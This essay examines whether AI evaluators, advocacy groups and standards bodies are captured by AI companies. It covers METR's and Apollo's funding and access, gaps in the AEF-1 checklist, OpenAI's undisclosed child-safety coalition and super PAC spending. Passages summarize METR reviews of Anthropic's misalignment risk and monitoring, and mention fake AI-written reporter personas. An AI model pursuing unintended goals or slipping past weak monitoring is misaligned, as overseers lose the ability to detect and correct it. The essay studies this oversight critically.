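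OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work may be useful to OpenAI without being an independent check on it. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire wants to remain independent, although it may hope for another offer.

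### Gaps in AEF-1

The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's December 2025 standard, as an example of good terms. AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators fill in and publish with their reports. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compares AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science, argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes, and raises five main objections.

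**Recent and future jobs.** One checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who recently left the company, or hopes to join it soon, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job.

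Bak-Coleman is right about the wording of that question, but another clause of AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and METR disclosed the job talks in the same report. That clause does not always work. Bak-Coleman found that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention this. A question with a fixed period, such as four years, would have covered this case. OpenAI's protocol for its embedded evaluators already provides for cooling-off periods.

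**Competitors' stakes.** AEF-1 bars "the system provider", meaning the company under evaluation, from controlling the evaluator, but it does not bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public record does not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

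A stake like this might make an evaluator too harsh on OpenAI, whereas a contract with OpenAI might make it too lenient. Outsiders can't tell which bias is stronger, so they can't assume that the two cancel out. One possible compromise comes from medicine, where two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing product take part in discussions but not vote on the recommendations affected. The forum's September letter is also stricter than AEF-1 here. It says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, though it would probably still allow a small shareholding.

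Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives shares in an AI company to a sister, accepts a job offer from her during the evaluation, and takes funding from a charity run by their father, who invested in the company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal any of these ties. The general clause on potential conflicts might, but it leaves the decision to the person with the conflict. It would be easy to add a question about close relatives who work for the company or own its shares.

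AEF-1 cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about whether it will be invited back. This is the most serious objection, because it applies to every evaluator that needs access, including those with no jobs, shares or relatives to declare. Disclosure does little to help, since readers already know the evaluator wants to return. The forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation, such as lawsuits and lost funding. But a company could choose a different evaluator the next year and say it wanted a fresh view.

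**Donors' holdings.** AEF-1 does not require anyone to disclose the shares an evaluator's donors own in AI companies. This matters because many large AI safety donors own such shares. A yearly public list of donors' holdings would close most of this gap.

Any of these gaps could hide a captured evaluator, and most would be easy to close. Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but these examples, like the earlier map of funders and staff, do not show that anyone changed a finding.

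### METR and the five tests

METR has published more about its dealings with AI companies than most evaluators have, so it is the easiest to judge.

METR's record on test A, unwelcome findings, is fairly good. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* stated that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report.

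Its October review dealt with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called Anthropic's new report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Material missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

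This review was still done under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording and details but none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. But when a company holds a veto, the public sees only the reviews it chose not to block, and an evaluator may write with the veto in mind. The October agreement removes the veto, which should make METR's later criticism easier to interpret.

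In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

How much these findings harmed Anthropic is harder to judge. NPR reports that METR's work on the acceleration of research there alarmed people in the field and led some to call for new regulation. But the company listed its shares that same month at a record valuation, so investors do not seem to have been very worried. In October and November METR also agreed with the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic, that the risk was low. That judgement could be correct. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic could have agreed without publishing so many reasons to doubt the company's case.

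METR fails part of test B. No AI company can end its funding, but Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator and could end its access. METR's work with OpenAI and other companies reduces the damage that any one of them could do by ending access.

Test C is whether METR has backed binding rules that its funders oppose. METR's president testified to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents. METR also commented on a proposed American reporting rule in 2024, and it advises the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. These activities are compatible with supporting strict rules, but they do not show that METR took a side on a particular rule that the AI companies opposed.

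METR does well on test D, disclosure. It has disclosed its free use of models, its staff's social ties, the job talks, the companies' rights to redact and the existence of important redactions. It names many of its donors, though not how much each gave. Some of its funding was recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose backer Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic. Publishing the amounts and the contracts would supply most of what is missing.

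Nobody can yet apply test E, which requires better results than at comparable companies, because there are only a handful of frontier companies and those that invite evaluators may already have been more careful.

METR's criticisms make it unlikely that Anthropic decides what METR concludes. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic doesn't influence what METR leaves out, and METR says in its own report that its relationships with AI companies have affected what it omits.

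### Apollo's case for payment

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It wants AI evaluation to become an established industry like others, and thinks evaluators should be paid fairly until a better system exists. It refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as grants and investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on its evaluation.

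Charity may not pay for enough evaluators, which is one argument for letting them charge the companies they evaluate. Donors also have their own interests, and a company's fee is at least visible. METR's experience also suggests that refusing fees does not make an evaluator independent of the company, because it still needs access.

But an evaluator that companies pay depends on them for income as well as access. METR loses information if a company drops it, while Apollo may also lose income and perhaps have to dismiss staff. Apollo's rule against payment for favourable results does not remove this risk, since a fixed fee also stops when the client leaves. Outsiders could estimate the risk if Apollo published each company's share of its income. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Large purchases of it by a frontier company would be another form of commercial business that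 the forum's letter excludes.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An independent evaluator is of limited use if companies ignore it. Stephen Casper and three colleagues investigated whether companies do so in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, of which 211 were adverse findings about a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company.

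They judged that 179 of the 211 adverse findings concerned a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A company counted as having responded only if it publicly documented a specific remedy, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and attributed it to the finding. Companies that fixed the problem quietly were therefore counted as not responding. Companies have reason not to announce fixes, because doing so draws attention to the fault. The study therefore shows only that outsiders can seldom confirm that an evaluation led to a change.

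These results make test A harder to interpret. Evaluators publish adverse findings fairly often, which is evidence against widespread capture, although many of the reports came from academics and governments. But a company that can safely ignore a finding has little reason to suppress it. An evaluator whose findings can be ignored could be entirely honest and still give the company the appearance of supervision, which is what Olney thought the railways would get from their commission.

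### Ways to choose and pay evaluators

A pooled levy would stop evaluators from depending on any one company for money. Every frontier company would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and a board that the companies do not control would distribute the money. If the companies had a combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year. Apollo could then charge a fair price without billing the company it was testing. However, the company could still refuse to give Apollo access, and the companies might jointly lobby to keep the levy small.

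A second remedy is to have someone other than the AI company choose the evaluator. Good evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants went on to pollute less.

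The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved by itself. A chimney's emissions are also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI company's monitoring is good enough. And random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified evaluators, while METR and Apollo already work with several of the same companies. But with random assignment, an evaluator would no longer have to please a company to get its next assignment there.

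Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs an institute for AI auditing, and many co-authors proposed a broader scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would get deep, secure access to non-public information and check a company's safety claims against it. The scheme has four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Levels like these would help the public see that long-term access to a company's internal tools justifies more confidence than six weeks with a handful of models. The scheme also needs auditors to be chosen and paid independently of the company, because a high level would mean little if the company could pick a friendly auditor.

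None of these remedies gives an evaluator a right of access. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal rules for access and for how companies must respond to findings, fix problems and prove they have fixed them. A law could require frontier companies to admit an assigned evaluator and to answer each serious finding publicly by a deadline. Without such a law, a company could still sign a multi-year agreement that it may not end or narrow because of an unfavourable finding. Anyone judging an embedded evaluator should check whether its contract includes this protection.

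## AI advocacy groups funded by AI companies and investors

Advocacy groups, unlike evaluators, seldom need access to unreleased models. AI companies and investors can still fund them, and a respected group can improve a company's reputation in return. In California, OpenAI set up its own child-safety group.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In 2025 the California legislature passed AB 1064, a bill sponsored by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot, one that can sustain a humanlike relationship with its user, if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with a child. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other industry groups opposed the bill. Governor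 Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), Newsom thought the bill might amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products, and promised to work on another bill the next year.

Common Sense Media then submitted a ballot measure on 22 October that kept the bill's central prohibition and added independent safety audits, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. OpenAI responded with its own measure, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussed that December.

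On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. In its announcement, which named OpenAI in the headline, Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text. The act would require companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls, stop targeting children with advertisements and submit to audits. California's attorney general would enforce the rules. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told KQED that Common Sense Media was an appealing partner because voters, lawmakers and parents trusted the group.

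Common Sense Media made concessions. The announcement describes required safeguards against self-harm content and emotional dependence, whereas the first measure prohibited offering children chatbots with such capabilities at all. The announcement also doesn't mention a ban on internet-enabled devices in schools. In return, the nonprofit no longer faced a rich opponent with a competing measure. It could have made this bargain for entirely honest reasons.

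### Telling the state, but not the partners

On 8 January, the day before the merger became public, three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee to promote the measure. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form the company filed with the state two weeks later, names the committee as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI", followed by a reference to child safety. Anyone who looked up the coalition in California's campaign finance records could have found OpenAI's name.

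Most of the child-safety groups that the coalition approached did not check who funded it. The San Francisco Standard reported this on 1 April, and the fullest summary is *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026), on the blog of a company that sells privacy software. The coalition's emails in February described the measure as sponsored by Common Sense and mentioned OpenAI only in a legally required notice, in small print on an attached flyer. In March the coalition wrote again, without the notice, to ask groups to endorse a list of principles for children's AI safety. Its homepage and members page did not mention OpenAI either.

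The small print may have disappeared because the March emails no longer promoted a ballot measure, in which case the coalition may have obeyed the law both times. But election law exists to protect voters, and a nonprofit that lets a campaign use its name has a separate reason to know who is paying for it, because its own reputation is at stake.

Two of the 14 organisations that the coalition listed at its public launch on 17 March resigned when they learned of OpenAI's role, and another first heard of it from the Standard's reporter. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role beforehand and declined to join. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, told the Standard that the website met the "classic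 definition of astroturfing", the practice of passing off a company's campaign as a grassroots one. OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's questions before Gizmodo published *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*.

### What became of the measure

By the time of the March emails, Common Sense Media and OpenAI had put the ballot measure on hold and were trying to get similar rules through the legislature. Opponents wanted them to withdraw it completely. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that wrote to OpenAI, objecting that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT.

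The legislature's own bill, SB 1119, built on the measure's framework, but the version before the Assembly committee on 1 July let any child who suffered actual harm from a violation sue for damages. Common Sense Media supported the bill. Neither OpenAI nor the coalition appears in the committee's list of supporters and opponents.

In the last week of August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak to Newsom about the bill, according to a Politico report described in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly. On Friday 28 August lawmakers amended the bill, partly to narrow the situations in which families could sue. In a letter to Newsom dated the same day, OpenAI (2026) strongly supported the bill and cited its own "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act".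 The legislature passed the bill the following Monday. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have won a concession, but other companies and trade associations had also objected to the bill's penalties, and nobody has shown who secured the change.

Even after the amendment, the bill's enforcement provisions were tougher on OpenAI than the ballot measure's. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* explains that families could still sue over failures in crisis referrals, notices to parents, default protections and the prevention of harmful outputs. The announcement of the ballot measure had mentioned enforcement only by the attorney general.

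Zukas and Gizmodo also point out that Altman, who has a role in the age verification company World, could profit from a law that requires age verification. This is a fair concern about the ballot measure, but it applies much less to the final bill, SB 1119, which relies on an age signal that parents set on a child's phone or computer. A chatbot company would not need to buy anything from World to receive that signal.

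### Scoring the coalition

| Warning sign | Present? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The funder hides its role | Yes, from partners | The website and the March emails left OpenAI out, although state filings named it |
| 2. The funder can stop the money | Yes | OpenAI was the only funder as of April 2026 |
| 3. The funder chooses questions, people or wording | Largely | OpenAI's lawyers founded the committee, but Common Sense Media says it wrote the measure |
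| 4. Responsibility moves to users | Slightly | Parents would get controls to manage, but most duties fell on companies |
| 5. Rules need more research first | No | The coalition wanted rules quickly |
| 6. The costliest harm is missing or blurred | No | The measure covered self-harm and emotional dependence |
| 7. It appears when binding law is near | Yes | It began three months after the veto, with a new bill promised |
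| 8. It opposes binding law or offers a substitute | Partly | It backed a binding law, but one that critics considered weaker than the alternatives |
| 9. Members that break its rules suffer nothing | Does not apply | It set no rules for members |

The second, third and seventh signs add little here, because any company that sponsors a ballot measure will fund the committee, choose who runs it and start it when a law is expected. The first sign is much more informative, because a sponsor can easily disclose its role by putting its name at the top of an email. To the groups it recruited, the coalition was a front group, because OpenAI had created it but its publicity presented it as independent. It was less secretive than the tobacco council's special projects and about as easy to expose as Citizens for Fire Safety.

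The warning signs based on messaging did not reveal what mattered most to the critics. The measure described the harm to children quite fully, and the dispute was over who could take a company to court for causing it. The enforcement clauses are therefore the first part to read when comparing a company's preferred bill with a rival one.

### The election groups

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and favours light regulation. It raised more than $140 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. In response, former members of Congress Brad Carson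 and Chris Stewart set up Public First Action to support AI safeguards.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action and its super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors in 2026 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on primaries | $27.4 million | $23.3 million |
| Spending on general elections, to 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
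| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Bores, a Democrat running for Congress, had sponsored New York's AI safety law as a state legislator. The two sides spent over $21 million on his candidacy. The side that wanted more regulation spent more, and over half of its election spending went on Bores.

OpenAI has tried to keep its distance from Leading the Future. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that wants stricter rules for technology companies, says this is dishonest. Brockman gave his own money, and a company is not responsible for every donation its executives make. But before the launch, Lehane had discussed the idea with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs and had advised Brockman on political spending. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe how unhappy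 OpenAI staff put pressure on Brockman over the donations.

Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, and later clarified that the group could not spend the money on election advertisements. This condition restricts the group less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for staff and issue advertisements, which frees other donors' money for elections. The gift made up about 40% of the nearly $50 million the group had raised by late February 2026.

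A third election group, Innovation Council Action, has not disclosed its donors. Outsiders therefore cannot say which companies, if any, it answers to.

### Paid influencers and invented critics

Leading the Future has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which campaigns against state AI laws. Unlike super PACs, nonprofits of this kind do not have to report their donors. In May 2026 Wired reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to portray Chinese AI as a threat, while steering them away from technical questions about AI safety. Viewers might reasonably take the videos for the influencers' own opinions.

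Some of the online campaigning used people who did not exist. In April, an employee of Encode, a group that supports AI regulation, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found no trace of him, and linked the AI-written news site he claimed to work for to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm founded by one of Leading the Future's two leaders. The evidence for who funded the site is circumstantial, and the headline is worded cautiously, as "appears to be funding it".

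The evidence in the second case is stronger. In June the Midas Project, a watchdog group, linked several fake accounts to Build American AI. One of them, "@JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI and posted pro-China opinions and memes that encouraged violence. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy, but this reply does not deny a connection to them. Tyler Johnston, who wrote the April article, also founded the Midas Project, so the two investigations are not independent.

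The fake critic goes beyond what the first warning sign was meant to detect. The tobacco companies secretly paid scientists, but those scientists were at least real people. An account invented to make opponents look dangerous deceives the public about what those opponents think.

### The same signs for both sides

| Warning sign | Leading the Future and Build American AI | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
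| Hidden funder | The super PAC reports its donors; the nonprofit has used paid influencers and fake accounts | Anthropic announced its gift; the group need not name others |
| Funder can stop the money | Yes, a few donors provide much of it | Yes, Anthropic's share is large |
| Funder chooses people or wording | An OpenAI executive took part in early talks | Anthropic set one condition on spending; no public sign that it chose messages |
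| Costliest harm missing | Often, since much of the publicity is about something else | Not shown; its treatment of Anthropic is the thing to check |
| Appears when law is near | Yes | Yes |
| Opposes binding law | Yes, especially state laws | No |

Neither group shows much of the fourth or fifth sign, and the ninth does not apply to them. The sixth is hard to judge for Leading the Future, because a group can win elections without discussing AI. The Washington Post reported in May that a super PAC funded by the technology industry was running advertisements about immigration enforcement.

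Leading the Future is an industry lobby that does not claim to protect the public from AI, so "captured" is the wrong word for it. Its offshoot is accused of deception. Public First Action does claim to make AI safer, and it depends heavily on Anthropic, a company it wants the government to regulate. Its support for transparency rules is some evidence against capture, since they would bind Anthropic too. Its support for limits on exporting advanced chips is much weaker evidence, because those limits mostly hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A much better test would be a bill that Anthropic opposed and other safety groups supported. Public First Action would pass test C if it backed that bill.

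### Does talk of extinction serve AI companies?

People who distrust the industry disagree about which messages help it. Some believe AI companies benefit when people discuss human extinction. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies the social effects of automated systems, made a version of this argument in April 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulatory capture. Some critics think talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI is doing now, while Sacks complains that it leads to rules that favour large companies over small ones.

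Most AI companies have not welcomed laws against catastrophic risks, and some investors have fought them, which is evidence that warnings of catastrophe don't help the industry as a whole. In May 2023 Altman signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but Time magazine reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for changes, and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. In 2026 Leading the Future spent more against the sponsor of New York's safety law than on any other candidate.

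The charge is more plausible against particular companies. Anthropic has supported several safety laws, and a company that already publishes safety plans will find it cheaper to obey a law requiring them. Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI, too, asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had urged the state to avoid duplicating requirements that companies faced elsewhere. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, attributes such changes to public wariness of AI, which she says is now so great that companies cannot oppose every rule, so the next best thing is to place themselves "in the driver's seat".

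Kak's account fits OpenAI's conduct in California quite well, but it describes how companies shape rules once rules look likely, and does not depend on anyone talking about extinction. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up would not have to meet them. Any protection the law gives Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore mainly from each other and a few other very large companies.

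As with the fire marshals, judging a company's support for a bill requires asking whom the bill would bind. Senator Blackburn's office announced in May 2026 that OpenAI had endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act. That bill mainly targets social media companies such as Meta, OpenAI's rival, so the endorsement is weak evidence that OpenAI accepts limits on itself. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 is better evidence, because that bill plainly covers ChatGPT.

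Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with about 10,800 people, reading about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about it but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. The experiments measured individuals' reactions to headlines, so they cannot show how a legislature divides its time or a newspaper its space. California's record suggests there is room for both subjects. The state passed a law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots in the same autumn, and returned to chatbots the next year. One of Public First Action's advertisements also praised a senator's work on children's online safety.

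The distraction argument is still useful for judging individual organisations. A group would show the sixth warning sign if it took money from a chatbot company and discussed only extinction while that company faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

### Who gains from waiting for evidence?

The opposite view is that AI companies benefit when people say the risks are unproven. Stephen Casper, who later led the Belfer Center's study of evaluations, made this case with David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They worry that requiring a very high standard of proof before any rule passes will lead governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure, though they do not object to evidence itself. Companies also hold much of the relevant information and decide what to release. Casper and colleagues compare calls for "evidence-based" AI policy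 with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s and the oil industry's in the 1980s. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules.

Outsiders can check whether someone sincerely wants more evidence by looking at their position on audits, incident reports and access for researchers. A sincere person should support these measures even while opposing other restrictions, whereas someone who mainly wants delay will tend to oppose these measures too.

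TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, argued in its comments on SB 1119 that California had "no empirical record" showing whether its 2025 chatbot law was working. In the same comments, it objected to independent audits, which would have helped to create such a record, and noted that lawmakers had removed an audit requirement from the 2025 law after discussions with industry. It cited the cost of audits and the risk of exposing confidential information. Both are real concerns, but the bill already kept audit reports confidential and let only vetted researchers see the data.

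TechNet's point about timing was stronger. Companies do not have to start reporting under the 2025 law until July 2027, so a legislator could sensibly wait for the first reports. TechNet would clearly show the fifth warning sign if it asked for more time again after those reports arrived, or if it could not say what result would change its position.

SB 1119 passed with its audits intact despite the argument for waiting. The industry has had more success removing provisions that would produce evidence. Lawmakers also removed independent audits from SB 53, and San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments weakened a requirement for companies to report hacking incidents. The public record does not always show who asked for each change. But together, these changes fit the theory of Casper and colleagues better than the industry's lobbying fits the theory about extinction.

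A delay to gather evidence can also lead to a law. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, California gave a group of scholars the definite task of providing guidance. Their report became the basis for SB 53, a weaker law that Newsom signed a year later. When an organisation asks a government to wait, it is reasonable to ask who will collect the evidence and by when, and whether the organisation will support a law that requires companies to provide it.

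## AI industry forums and standards committees

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to explain how their safety plans take account of technical standards and practices the industry agrees on. Whoever writes them therefore has some influence over what the law achieves. AI companies are openly members of the bodies that do much of this work, so their presence alone is not a sign of hidden funding.

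How much companies' presence matters depends on what the body claims to be. The Frontier Model Forum is a trade body, so it shouldn't be expected to police the companies that fund it. The Partnership on AI includes charities and universities as well as companies, and so claims to speak for more than the industry. The European standards committee JTC 21 can write text that helps decide whether a company has obeyed the law.

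### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, five days after the White House published its voluntary commitments, which included setting up or joining such a forum. Amazon and Meta joined later, and BBB National Programs' *Chris Meserole*, a short profile of the Forum's executive director, lists all six as members.

Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes an "industry-supported non-profit" funded by its members' fees and governed by a board of their representatives. The third warning sign, a funder's control over questions, people or wording, is therefore fully present, but the Forum discloses it. According to the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders had also promised an advisory board "drawing from a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only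 the board of member companies.

The Forum says it does not lobby, which is some evidence against the eighth sign. But its members lobby for themselves, and one of the Forum's official tasks is to support the development of standards, so its views can still influence what laws require.

The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole* reports that in October 2023 the four founders and several philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers. They chose an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, to run it with advice from a committee that included company experts, which gave the companies less control than if their own board had picked the grants. The sum is small, though. Anthropic alone later gave twice as much to Public First Action.

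The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments gives a better idea of what the members can agree on. The Forum lists three reasons to bring in outsiders: to check the company's own tests, to test the model by different methods, and to supply expertise the company lacks. Only the first two involve any scrutiny of the company. The Forum acknowledges that scrutiny is useful because outsiders who repeat a company's tests often find "subtle but important issues", such as mistakes in how the company ran the tests.

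But the report leaves the main decisions to the companies, which bring in assessors "where appropriate" and choose when and how deeply the assessors look. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks for much more. The Frontier Model Forum also states that the report describes its members' practices "rather than prescribed standards", so a member could keep out every outside assessor without breaking any rule in it.

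The ninth warning sign is that members who break the rules face no penalty. The Forum's report contains no such rules, whereas Responsible Care at least had codes, and the Forum's description of its governance mentions no way to discipline a member. Antitrust law may rule out harsh penalties here too, but it would probably not stop the Forum from publishing a table of which members had let in outside assessors before each major release.

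### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and promised a board with equal numbers of company and non-company directors. Companies give it unrestricted support, so they cannot tie their money to a particular project. This rule deals with part of the third warning sign but does less about the second, because a company that dislikes the Partnership's work can still decline to renew its support.

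In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically, and that civil society's role in the organisation was shrinking. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which a body with technology companies on its board was unlikely to support.

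Access Now complained that companies could point to their membership of the Partnership while behaving as before, which resembles Olney's idea of a barrier between the railways and the public. It did not accuse the companies of dictating what the Partnership published. Like BP's departure from the Global Climate Coalition, the resignation is useful evidence from an insider, but it is one group's judgement and is six years old. The Partnership could answer the complaint by listing company decisions that changed because of its recommendations.

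### The NIST consortium

The US government's consortium belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance and does not regulate AI companies. It began in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, universities and advocacy groups. The members' role is to help NIST develop voluntary methods for testing AI and managing its risks.

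In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium a new research agreement. The agreement dropped earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and included a request that members prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

These changes moved the consortium away from its original purpose, but they followed a change of president. Companies may have had nothing to do with them, in which case they are not evidence of capture. A government can redirect its own agency for political reasons, and could have done so just as easily if the consortium had included no companies.

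### How a European standard becomes a way to obey the law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, to manage risks and use suitable data, among other duties. The Act does not spell out how. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail. Their members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

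| Step | What happens | Where a company can have influence |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for standards on ten topics, including risk management and human oversight | Lobbying over the Act and the request |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the text | Sending several experts, or supplying the first draft |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments on the draft | Commenting in several countries |
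| Formal vote | National bodies vote | Sitting on the national committees that decide each vote |
| Review and citation | The Commission checks the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal | Lobbying the Commission |
| Use | A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply | Most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves |

The "presumption of conformity" in the last row gives a standard its legal weight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities must then prove that the company did not comply. A weak standard could therefore weaken the Act without anyone amending it.

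The Commission has some ways to prevent this. Seven of its officials are registered observers on JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after it is cited. The Commission also decided to assess the AI standards itself. It had used the consultancy Ernst & Young for earlier standards, but that firm works for companies in the industry and has staff on JTC 21.

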